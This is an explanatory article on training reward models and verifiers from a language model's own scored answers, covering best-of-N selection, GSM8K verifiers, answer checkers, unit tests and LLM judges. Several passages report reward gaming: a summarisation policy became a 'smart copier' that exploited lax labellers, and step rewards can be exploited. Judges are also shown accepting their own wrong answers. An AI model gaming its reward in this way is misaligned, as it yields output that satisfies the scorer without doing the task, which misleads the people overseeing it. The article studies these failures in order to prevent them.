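# Training a first reward model on a language model's own scored answers

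## What a reward model is and why its first labels are a problem

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number estimating the answer's quality. Training a language model by trial and error can involve millions of answers, far more than people can read, so a reward model has to score nearly all of them.

The answers come from another model, the *policy*, which is the language model that its developers want to improve. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards they bring. A policy is the rule that picks the next action, which for a language model is the next piece of text.

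A reward model is built much like a language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual design, in which developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the finished answer into one number, the score. The model has to learn to make this score reflect the answer's quality. It learns from examples that already carry a *label*, the value it should predict. If the labels record whether answers are correct, the score estimates correctness, and the reward model is called a *verifier*.

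### What the score is for

Developers use the score in two ways. In reinforcement learning the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The other use leaves the policy as it is. In *best-of-N* selection the policy writes N answers to the same question x, and the user receives the one with the highest score:

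chosen answer = whichever of y₁, …, y_N has the largest r(x, y)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to question x. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) sorts its literature under much the same two headings, though it counts as selection some searches that score an answer while it is still half written.

A wrong score in best-of-N spoils one reply, but in reinforcement learning it changes the policy and so affects later replies too. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two uses. When 113 reward models were used to choose among 16 answers from one policy, their accuracy on the benchmark predicted the quality of their choices well (a correlation of 0.87). Benchmark accuracy was a much poorer guide for the 17 reward models used in reinforcement learning. Every reward model with a middling or better score gave about the same result, unless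 it was built from a different base model than the policy or trained on a different set of prompts. In those cases the trained policy did markedly worse, even when the reward model had a top benchmark score.

### One problem, four answers

A small invented example shows what a label can and cannot record. *A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each. She sells 10 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 2. How many bags does she fill?* The right answer is 7. Suppose the policy writes four answers:

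| Answer | Working | Final answer | Correct final answer? | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 10 = 14; 14 ÷ 2 = 7 | 7 | yes | none |
| B | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 10 = 16; 16 ÷ 2 = 8 | 8 | no | the subtraction |
| C | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 ÷ 2 = 12 | 12 | no | the division, which bags the sold rolls too |
| D | 4 + 10 = 14; 14 ÷ 2 = 7 | 7 | yes | the addition |

Answer D adds the number of trays to the number of rolls. The sum is meaningless, but it happens to equal the number of rolls left over, so the final answer is correct.

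The simplest label is a mark on a single answer, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. A *preference pair* instead records which of two answers to the same question is better. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes a single-answer example as a question, an answer and a mark, and a preference example as a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Each format needs its own loss function, the formula that measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels.

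The marks here convert easily into four pairs: A over B, A over C, D over B and D over C. No pair compares A with D, the comparison a maths teacher would care about most. You can't convert pairs back into marks, because a preferred answer may still be wrong. A person might well prefer B to C because B at least has the right plan, even though both are wrong. Lambert points out that a model trained on pairs learns only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes none of its predictions. Such a model can pick the best of four answers, but its scores don't show whether all four are wrong, which a verifier should be able to detect.

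Labels also differ in how much of the answer they cover. An *outcome label* scores the whole answer by its result, so A and D get a 1 and B and C get a 0. *Step labels* score each line of working, which separates D from A. They also need a convention for steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake, such as the last line of B, which divides 16 by 2 correctly although the 16 is wrong. The labels Lambert describes mark whether the step itself is correct, so a step can be marked correct even when the solution is no longer on track.

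*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcome rewards and step rewards. Outcome rewards are easy to collect when there is a way to check the result, but they don't show which step caused a failure. Step rewards give more detailed feedback, but they are harder to collect and, when badly specified, easier for a policy to exploit.

Answers like D are common, at least in small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems like the baker's, between 44% and 63% of the correct final answers, depending on the model, rested on reasoning that fell below the study's threshold for soundness. A different threshold would change these figures, so they indicate that the share is large but don't measure how many solutions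 are outright wrong. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found that the frontier models of its day also reached correct final answers to olympiad problems through fallacious steps.

### Nobody has labelled this policy's answers

Suppose a team wants a reward model for a new policy. The reward model will have to score this policy's answers, but nobody has labelled any yet. Labelled answers from other models may be available, and the obvious shortcut is to train on those.

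Different models make different kinds of mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had language models check solutions by other language models. One of the checkers, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker model's errors tended to be easy to spot, such as self-contradictions. The stronger model would miss a case early on and then reason consistently to the end, so its wrong solution looked correct. Labelled answers from the weaker model would therefore give a reward model many examples of self-contradictions but very few of missed cases.

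*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a mismatch. The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its search for a solution was guided by reward models trained on other models' answers. One was trained on a Mistral model's answers, which averaged 237 tokens (word fragments). It gave high scores to short responses, and the search ended in a wrong answer. Another was trained on a DeepSeek model's answers, which averaged 333 tokens, and the search reached the right answer in a longer response. This is a single case, but across a test set of competition problems, searches guided by either reward model did worse than a majority vote among the policy's answers.

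Borrowed labels can still help. In the same experiments, reward models that had learned largely from Qwen models' answers improved the Llama policy a good deal. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) also reports mixed results. Outcome reward models trained on a weaker model's answers lost accuracy when choosing among a stronger model's, but in another pairing a reward model with weaker training data still helped. The team with the new policy can't tell in advance whether borrowed labels will work for it. To find out, it needs some labelled answers from its own policy, and it may as well train on those.

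### Asking people to choose

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Their policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Its tasks were to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts.

For each prompt, the policy wrote four answers and a paid labeller picked the best. The team used four answers instead of two because labellers spend much of their time reading the prompt, and one reading could then cover more answers. They started the reward model as a copy of the policy's weights with a new final layer, reasoning that a model needs to understand language before it can score it. They then trained it to give the highest scores to the answers the labellers had picked.

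Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward that had a brake on it:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here ρ is the initial policy, π is the policy being trained, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The more likely an answer is under π compared with ρ, the larger the penalty. One purpose of the penalty was to keep the policy writing the kind of text for which the reward model's scores were still meaningful.

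For the two style tasks, 5,000 human choices were enough, and labellers preferred the trained policy to the original at least 86% of the time. Summaries took up to 60,000 choices, and the starting problem returned. As training changed the policy, its early answers, which had been labelled, became unlike the ones it now wrote. Ziegler and colleagues therefore kept collecting choices on fresh answers and retraining the reward model. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries about two times in three over those from a policy trained with only early labels, although the team warned that training runs varied considerably and that repeating them with human labellers was expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a cheaper partial remedy, which is to retrain the reward model on the old labels but give more weight to answers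 that the current policy is likely to write.

The human choices were unreliable. Two labellers shown the same four answers agreed on the best one 38% of the time for cheerful continuations and 46% of the time for Reddit summaries, where random picking would give 25%. Even the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time. They had earlier tried ratings from 1 to 10 but gave them up because good labellers used the scale differently from one another and the ratings drifted as the policy changed.

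The summaries also went wrong. The trained policy became what the team called a "smart copier", lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and copying is quick to check for. The team suspected that some labellers were checking for little else. The reward model learned whatever the labellers were actually rewarding, and the policy learned to produce it.

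### Swapping the choices for automatic scores

Sixty thousand choices require a lot of paid reading, and the policy went through two million answers in training. When questions have checkable answers, most of that reading is unnecessary. The *scorer*, the source of the correctness scores that become labels, can be a program that compares final answers, a suite of software tests, or a *judge*, which is a language model prompted to assess answers. A person can also be a scorer, but has to be paid. With 10,000 word problems and an answer key, a team can sample 100 answers to each problem and get a million labels without anyone reading the answers. The labels all describe its own policy's answers, and the team can produce a new batch whenever the policy changes. Lambert traces verifiers of this kind to work on grade-school maths by Cobbe and colleagues in 2021, and attributes the rise of judges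 to the cost of human preference data.

Ziegler and colleagues had tried a version of the swap. For the cheerful-continuation task, they replaced the labellers with a classifier trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. The training method worked, since a reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of the classifier's choices served nearly as well as the classifier itself. But when people compared a policy trained towards the classifier's scores with one trained on 5,000 human choices, they preferred the human-trained one in 77% of cases. The sentiment of a product review is close to what the labellers meant by "positive and happy", but the difference was enough to make the results worse. The gap should be smaller for arithmetic, because correctness is much better defined than cheerfulness, but the example of the rolls shows that some gap remains.

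A reward model can learn the scorer's errors, because the scorer's labels are its only information about which answers are correct. Random errors partly cancel out over many examples. Systematic errors are worse because the model can learn them as a pattern. If the labels favor short answers, for example, the model can learn to prefer short answers as readily as it learns to prefer answers with correct subtraction.

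Patterned errors are especially likely when the scorer resembles the policy. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models wrong answers to questions about medical images and asked them to accept or reject each one, without saying which model had written it. After adjusting for each model's overall leniency, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that write tests for their own repairs, where a test can rest on the same misreading of the problem as the repair. Before special training, 26.8% of the repairs that passed such tests were correct. Training the agent to write tests that catch wrong repairs raised the figure to only 41.7%.

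A program that compares final answers with a key is not related to the policy in this way, since the 7 in the key came from another source. But it will mark answer D correct every time, even though D reaches 7 by adding trays to rolls. A reward model trained on these marks will learn to treat that as a valid way to count what is left.

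## The basic procedure: sample answers, mark them, train on the marks

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) set out the procedure that later work still follows. The OpenAI team paid people to write the 8,500 word problems of GSM8K, with worked solutions, and reserved about 1,000 for testing. Because the marks would depend on the answer key, other workers solved every problem again, and the team fixed or discarded any problem whose answers disagreed.

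### Three steps

The policy was a GPT-3 model, usually with 6 billion or 175 billion parameters. Training the verifier took three steps:

1. Fine-tune the policy on the 7,500 training problems and their written solutions for two epochs, meaning two passes through the data.
2. Sample 100 answers from the policy for each training problem, and mark each answer by whether its final number matches the key.
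3. Train a verifier on the marked answers for one epoch.

The second step yields 750,000 marked answers. Some of those marked correct will have reached the right number by bad reasoning, as answer D does. For a new question, the system uses best-of-N selection with 100 answers.

Cobbe and colleagues compared this with a policy fine-tuned for longer that gave a single answer. The 6-billion-parameter policy with a verifier did slightly better than the 175-billion-parameter policy without one, so the verifier improved results about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. By a rough count, though, writing 100 answers with a 6-billion-parameter model and scoring each with another model of that size takes about seven times as much computation as writing one answer with the large model.

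The verifier did not help when the training set contained only a few problems. The team attributed this to memorisation. A verifier trained on 100 marked answers to the baker's problem can predict every mark by memorising that 7 is right, which doesn't help it mark answers to other problems. With enough different problems, learning to recognise sound reasoning works better than memorising answers. The small sets had 100 marked answers for every problem, but too few different problems. The 175-billion-parameter verifiers needed fewer problems than smaller verifiers did to outperform the fine-tuned policy.

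The team trained the policy for only two epochs to keep its answers varied. When they trained a 6-billion-parameter policy for up to 100 epochs, its accuracy with one guess rose almost throughout. But the share of test problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. The policy was becoming overconfident and exploring fewer ways to solve each problem. This gives the verifier fewer kinds of mistake to learn from and, later, fewer good answers to choose among.

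### A prediction after every token

A verifier can give one score at the end of an answer or a running score after every token. Cobbe and colleagues tried both and preferred the running score. They trained it with squared error. If z is the answer's mark (1 or 0) and vₜ is the verifier's prediction after token t, the loss at that token is

(vₜ − z)²

Every token in an answer carries the same mark, including the correct opening steps of an answer that later goes wrong. This makes the labels noisy, but it also trains the running score to estimate the probability that the policy will finish correctly from each point, because the prediction that minimises squared error is the average mark of all answers that begin the same way.

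For example, three of the four answers to the baker's problem (A, B and C) begin with 4 × 6 = 24, and only A ends correctly, so the best prediction after that line is 1/3. The prediction rises to 1 after 24 − 10 = 14 and drops to 0 after 24 − 10 = 16. It is also 1 after answer D's meaningless 4 + 10 = 14.

The verifier that gave a running score learned more slowly but ended up more accurate than the one that gave a single final score, which soon began to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that scoring every token pushes the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout, while a single score lets it rely on memorising final answers. The single-score verifier did about as well as the running-score one when they added 20% *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorisation.

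The team also kept training the verifier to predict text as well as marks, adding the two losses together, which made it rank answers more accurately. Starting the verifier from the fine-tuned policy worked slightly better than starting from the original GPT-3 model. The team thought both choices helped because a verifier scores a policy's answers more accurately if it has learned how that policy writes.

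A verifier trained this way won't necessarily give a high score to answers like D. A mistake like adding trays to rolls leads to a wrong number on most problems, so most solutions that contain it are marked wrong. In one of five examples the team chose to display, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct final answer, but one hand-picked example can't show how often a verifier catches such answers.

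### Larger models and longer lists

Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the policy and the verifier separately. A large policy with a small verifier did much better than a small policy with a large verifier. They concluded that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse cues to tell a policy's good answers from its bad ones, without checking the solutions thoroughly.

Coarse cues may not be enough to judge a stronger model's answers. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers for coding agents, which are language models that fix reported bugs by editing files and running programs. The agent makes several attempts at each bug, and the verifier picks one. For an agent with 8 billion parameters, verifiers with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters did about equally well. An agent with 32 billion parameters fixed 56.6% of bugs when the smaller verifier chose among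 16 attempts, and 58.8% when the larger one did. The team suggests that the stronger agent makes subtler errors, which would fit the earlier finding that checkers missed far more of a strong model's mistakes than a weak one's. The difference is only 11 bugs out of 500, so this is modest support.

Sampling more candidates for a verifier to choose from improves accuracy only up to a point. In the GSM8K experiments, the 6-billion-parameter system's accuracy rose until there were about 400 candidates per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline to wrong answers that the verifier scores highly. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any correct answer. The chance of drawing at least one such answer is 10% with 100 candidates, 33% with 400 and 96% with 3,200.

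Taking a vote among the top-ranked answers reduces the damage, because one anomalous score no longer decides the result. The best results came from a vote among the top three to five answers when there were 100 candidates, and among about 30 when there were 3,200.

Voting is less practical for code, because two correct repairs rarely consist of the same text. There the verifier has to be good enough to choose alone, and the form of its score can matter. Tao and colleagues compared two designs, using the same training data and the same starting model. One had an added layer that outputs a number, the usual design for a reward model. The other answered "yes" or "no" in text, and its score was the probability of "yes" as a share of the two:

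r = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

The two designs performed about equally well with few candidates. With 16, the yes-or-no verifier raised the 8-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 42.2% to 49.6%, while the other design levelled off at 46.8%. OpenHands-Critic-32B, an older public verifier with an added scoring layer, got worse as the number of candidates grew, with 44.0% at 16. So the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw after 400 candidates can begin before 16 when the task is harder and the verifier is less suitable.

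### How many answers per problem

One hundred answers per problem is a lot, and it is more than many problems need. The verifier learns most from a problem when it sees both correct and incorrect answers to it. If the policy answers a problem correctly with probability p, then the chance that k independent samples include both kinds is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance that one answer is correct | 4 samples | 16 samples | 100 samples |
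|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 19% | 56% | 99% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 63% |

The formula is symmetric, so the row for 5% also holds for a problem that the policy gets right 95% of the time. Sixteen samples are enough for problems of medium difficulty, and the extra 84 help mainly with very easy or very hard ones. A team that can sample 1,600 answers could draw 100 for each of 16 problems or 16 for each of 100. The second plan looks better because the early verifiers failed when there were too few problems, though Cobbe and colleagues did not test this tradeoff directly.

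*Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier meant to run on a phone, where there is little room for a second model. The policy was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers sampled 16 answers from it for each of about 7,300 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and marked the roughly 117,000 answers against the key. The verifier is a single layer on top of the policy. After each answer, the system adds a short question asking whether the solution is correct, and the layer turns the policy's internal representation at that point into a score between 0 and 1.

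The phone does not simply return the highest-scoring answer. It adds up the scores of all the answers that reach the same result, and the result with the largest total wins:

total(a) = sum of r(x, yᵢ) over the answers yᵢ that end in a

On 500 test problems, the policy scored 71.0% with a single answer chosen without randomness. The results with several sampled answers were:

| Answers sampled | Plain majority vote | Vote weighted by the verifier |
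|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| 4 | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| 8 | 77.5% | 78.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from voting. The verifier helps most with two answers, because a plain vote can't choose between them when they differ. With eight answers it adds only 0.7 points, about as much as the results varied between random draws of answers, but it takes almost no compute to run.

Larger training sets still help in harder tasks. Tao and colleagues trained one verifier on 18,000 attempts at fixing bugs, of which 5,000 had succeeded, and another on a subset of 6,000. When choosing among 16 attempts by the 8-billion-parameter agent, the first verifier picked a successful fix for 49.6% of bugs and the second for 47.6%, a difference of ten bugs in 500. The gap widened as the number of candidates grew. Tripling the data may or may not be worth the effort for this gain when each example is a long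 session of editing and testing.

A verifier that starts out more capable may need far fewer examples. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) began with Qwen3-8B, which could already solve many competition problems. They used reinforcement learning to train it to compare two answers, explain its reasoning and rate each answer from 0 to 10. Before training, it gave nearly every answer a 10. Their maths data consisted of 3,634 pairs of answers to only 628 questions. The GPT-3 verifiers had to learn much of what a sound solution looks like from the marks, whereas this model mainly had to learn to apply abilities it already had.

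### Temperature

The samples also have to differ from one another, and developers control this with a setting called *temperature*. Before each token, the policy gives every possible next token a raw score s. The chance of picking a token is proportional to

exp(s / T)

where T is the temperature. Near zero, the policy picks the top-scoring token every time, and 100 samples would be 100 copies of one answer. Higher temperatures produce more variety, but they also produce slips that the policy would not make at a lower setting.

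Cobbe and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and found that using 1.0 instead made a negligible difference to the verifier. Bondarenko and colleagues also used 0.7, which lowered their policy's accuracy only slightly. A single answer sampled at 0.7 was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 71.0% at zero. The exact temperature seems not to matter much within this range, at least for maths.

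It is probably more important to sample the same way during training and use, as Bondarenko and colleagues did. If the training answers come from a much higher temperature, they will contain many random slips, and the verifier may learn to detect those rather than the policy's usual mistakes, which come from misunderstanding the problem.

### Problems where every answer gets the same mark

For some problems, all 16 answers are correct or all 16 are wrong, so there are no preference pairs between a correct and an incorrect answer. A verifier can still train on the individual marks, but it can predict them from the question alone, by learning that questions about trays and rolls are easy and number theory is hard. That would improve its average accuracy without helping it choose between two answers to the same question.

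One common response is to drop these problems. The maths collection that Garg and colleagues started from already excluded every question that a moderate-sized model always or never got right. That filter is only approximate for a new policy, which may fail on questions the other model sometimes solved. In the second stage of training, they also removed their hardest problems, after the verifier's ratings had begun to bunch around the middle of the scale.

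Problems where every answer is wrong provide less information than the number of answers suggests. Garg and colleagues looked at Qwen3-8B's answers to problems of varying difficulty, with 16 attempts per problem. Its wrong answers differed on moderately hard problems, but on problems it never solved, it tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Sixteen marks on such a problem may therefore cover little more than one mistake, and drawing 100 samples instead would mostly add copies of it.

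This also makes agreement a poor sign of correctness, because a majority vote on such a problem returns the repeated wrong answer with apparently strong support. If a team without an answer key treated the most common answer as correct, it would train its verifier to approve the policy's most common mistakes on the hardest problems.

Dropping every all-wrong problem also has a drawback, because a verifier in use will face questions where every candidate answer is wrong. Garg and colleagues wanted their verifier to detect these cases so that the system could try again. They included pairs in which both answers were wrong, and the verifier got better at recognising such pairs during training. A team can build these pairs from problems that the policy sometimes solves, so that the verifier can't rely on learning which questions are hard. But these pairs may not include the repeated mistakes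 that appear when the policy never succeeds.

### Whose answers to sample

Sampling from the policy itself lets the verifier learn from the mistakes it will have to catch. Bondarenko and colleagues even trained theirs on the compressed version of the model that would run on the phone, because compression changes the internal representations that the verifier reads.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in reinforcement learning. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a stronger model marked them. The researchers used the marked answers to train a 32-billion-parameter reward model that reasons before it scores. Training against this reward model raised the policy's average on five maths competitions from 35.2% to 43.4%, while training against the same model without the extra training raised it to 41.9%.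 The researchers report that reward models trained on another model's answers gave the policy less accurate guidance.

SWE-Lego provides limited evidence that matching a verifier's training data to the agent's behaviour helps. Tao and colleagues credit part of their verifier's success to this match. With 6,000 training examples, their verifier led to 47.6% of bugs being fixed, against 47.0% for a public verifier built for a different agent. That is a difference of three bugs in 500, and the verifiers also differed in size. The successful attempts in their verifier's training data also appear to come from a much larger model, whose work the agent had learned to imitate. If so, the agent did not produce those examples itself, and they matched its behaviour only in style.

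Other results show that verifiers can work well on answers from models they weren't trained with. Garg and colleagues trained a verifier on Qwen3-8B's answers, and it also worked on Qwen3-32B's. On a 2025 competition, it helped the larger model reach 77% accuracy with three-quarters of the text that majority voting needed. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) reports a similar result for embodied agents, which choose physical actions. A verifier raised the success rate of a 72-billion-parameter policy from 30% to 38%, although the verifier was about a twentieth of the policy's size and had never trained with it.

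Mohsin and colleagues provide more detailed evidence from the coding agent that learned to write tests for its own repairs. After training, its tests rejected 91% of wrong repairs that contained familiar kinds of artificial fault, up from 72%, and 74% of naturally occurring wrong repairs by other models, up from 51%. The natural mistakes were already harder to catch before training, when the gap was even larger. Training raised the rejection rate by 19 points on the familiar faults and by 23 on the natural ones, so what the agent learned carried over in full to unfamiliar mistakes.

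In robotics, where samples are expensive, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared a policy's own failures with three substitutes. A reward model for a robot arm watches a video of an attempt and estimates how far the task has progressed. The team adapted an existing reward model to five tasks, such as stacking cups and pouring, with examples from one of four sources:

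- attempts by the policy itself
- failures that a person staged by guiding the arm by hand
- videos of a person failing at the task with their own hands
- simulated failures

With five examples per task, the hand-guided failures helped most. The human videos, which contain no robot, taught the reward model to rank attempts better than the policy's own attempts did. Ten of the policy's attempts per task were about as useful as five hand-guided ones, but with twenty, the reward model did worse than with no adaptation. Training also lasted longer when there was more data, so the team could not tell whether the extra data or the longer training caused the decline.

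This comparison put the policy's own attempts at a disadvantage, because the test videos came from two other policies. The team ran a fairer test by using the reward models to train the original policy on three of the tasks. The policy succeeded in 40% of trials with the unadapted reward model and in 60% to 73% with the adapted ones. Hand-guided failures gave the highest rate, but the gap between 60% and 73% is only 36 successes against 44 in 60 trials, too small a difference to rank the sources with confidence. All four sources of failures gave better results than using no failures, and the policy's own failures showed no special advantage.

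A person staging failures can make each one different, while a policy may fail in the same way many times, as Qwen3-8B did on its hardest problems. This could explain why staged failures compare so well with a policy's own, although the robotics team did not test it. For maths and code, where the policy's own answers are easy to generate, a team can train mostly on those and add other models' wrong answers to the problems where its policy keeps failing in the same way.

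## How each answer is scored, and how often the score is wrong

Once a team has its sampled answers, a scorer has to mark each one. The main options are:

| Scorer | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | an answer key | correct or incorrect |
| Unit tests | test cases and a safe place to run code | pass or fail |
| Judge with a key | a language model and an answer key | a verdict, often after written reasoning |
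| Judge without a key | a language model | a verdict, a rating or a choice between two answers |
| Agreement | several answers to the same question | correct if the answer matches the most common one |
| Repeated completion | an answer key and a model that finishes partial solutions | a score for each step |

Two rates describe a scorer's mistakes. The *false-positive rate*, a, is the share of wrong answers it marks correct. The *false-negative rate*, b, is the share of correct answers it marks wrong. Many studies instead report *recall*, which is 1 − b, and *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Precision depends on a, b and the share of all answers that are correct, so the same scorer can have high precision on easy problems and low precision on hard ones.

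### Answer checkers

An answer checker finds the final answer in a solution, tidies it up and compares it with the key. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) describes a typical checker, which looks first for a boxed answer, then for a phrase such as "the answer is". If it finds neither, it takes the last number in the text. It allows a small tolerance when comparing numbers and, where it can, tests whether formulas are mathematically equivalent.

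Such programs rarely accept a wrong final answer, but they reject many correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on maths answers from a strong open model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and only 78% on one of the harder question sets. On general science questions, one checker accepted only 47% of the correct answers. The checkers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve more complex problems, whose answers the checkers often misjudge.

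Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, looked for the causes by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, so every rejection had to be an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. With the default settings of one widely used library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause one. Two configurations of that library disagreed on half of the rewrites. These results show that a setting few papers mention can change a large share of the labels, but they aren't error rates for real answers, because a policy won't produce these variations as often as Xin did.

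Xin also found false positives from a checker that accepted any number within 0.01% of the key. It accepted answers that were off by one only when the key was 10,000 or more. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the key was 10,000. Off-by-one mistakes are common in counting problems, which often have large answers.

Li and Zhu looked for such errors in about 255,000 answers that they had sampled to train and test a small reward model and marked with their checker. A judge that could see the answer key reviewed the answers the checker had not confirmed. It changed 7,650 labels from incorrect to correct and 138 the other way, together about 3.1% of all labels. If half of the answers were correct, the 7,650 would amount to a false-negative rate of about 6%. The 138 can't be used to estimate false positives, because the judge never saw the answers the checker had confirmed. Both counts are also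 accurate only if the judge was right.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a figure that looks far worse. The team collected 226,000 maths answers that a checker had rejected and gave them to two language models along with the key. Both models judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be correct. The team reviewed 200 of these by hand and found that the models were wrong about one. The most common cause of the checker's wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

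The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so it is not the false-negative rate. Suppose a checker rejects 14% of correct answers, the average Huang and colleagues found, and accepts no wrong ones. If the policy gets 82% of its answers right, about 39% of the rejected answers will be correct, because there are few wrong answers to reject.

An error in the answer key is harder to deal with, because even a perfect checker would reject every correct answer to that question. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, are wrong.

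Checkers also accept right answers reached by wrong reasoning, such as answer D to the baker's problem. These are false positives if the label is supposed to mean that the solution is sound, but not if it only means that the final answer is right. If about half of the correct final answers rest on unsound reasoning, roughly the share found for small models on GSM8K, a checker with 99% precision for final answers has only about 50% precision for sound solutions.

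### Unit tests

Two correct programs can look nothing alike, so a scorer for code runs the program on test inputs and checks the results. The scorer's usual mistake is to accept a wrong program, because the tests cover only some of the possible inputs. For example, a program meant to find the largest number in a list might start from 0 and switch to any larger number it finds. It passes every test that includes a positive number, but for the list −5, −3 it returns 0 instead of −3.

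Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, models' measured success rates fell by as much as 29%. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the longer tests were sometimes wrong too. Tests written by language models can be much too strict. In one audit of coding tasks, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to repair weak test suites rejected the known correct fix.

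Careful checks can bring both error rates close to zero. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes an audit of a program that checks the output of scientific computing tasks. In 1,200 cases, the program accepted three invalid outputs and rejected six valid ones. The six valid outputs had the right surface but used a different mesh from the reference. The audit used cases whose validity was known in advance, and a policy's own outputs may vary in ways those cases did not cover.

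### Judges with an answer key

A judge that can see the key has an easier job than one that has to solve the problem. It only needs to recognise that "seven bags" and 7 are the same answer, which is where answer checkers fail. But judges make more false positives. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Scorer | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
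|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |

In this case, replacing the checker with the language model would have made the labels worse in both directions.

Judges are more useful for the answers that a checker has rejected. Huang and colleagues tested small judges on such answers, of which roughly one in six was correct. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with no special training for the task, found 59% of the correct ones, and 79% of the answers it accepted were correct. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to compare answers with a key reached 86% and 90% on the same measures, so training for the task evidently mattered more than size. Many teams therefore use the checker first and the judge second, as Li and Zhu did.

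### Judges without an answer key

Without a key, the judge has to work out for itself whether the solution is right. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 language models on nine sets of problems, using them both to solve problems and to judge solutions. They measured the benefit of a judge by its *verifier gain*:

verifier gain = precision of the judge − accuracy of the policy

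Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time, and 75% of the answers the judge accepts are correct. Sampling until the judge accepts an answer will then give a correct answer about 75% of the time, a gain of 15 percentage points. In experiments with up to ten attempts per problem, this difference predicted the actual improvements well.

Models gained the least from judging their own answers and the most from judging those of a different model family. Lu and colleagues also compared the solutions of 12 models by converting each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The more a policy's solutions resembled the judge's own, the more of the policy's wrong answers the judge accepted. Models had already proved lenient towards their own wrong answers about medical images, and here the leniency extended to similar answers from other models. This is a correlation across pairs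 of models, so the cause could be something else that similar models share, such as the same gaps in knowledge. Either way, a judge from a different family than the policy is the safer choice.

A more capable judge can still have this problem. Training in reasoning made Qwen models better at judging answers from other model families but more likely to accept their own mistakes. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If so, the mistakes left in a finished solution are ones the model has already had a chance to catch.

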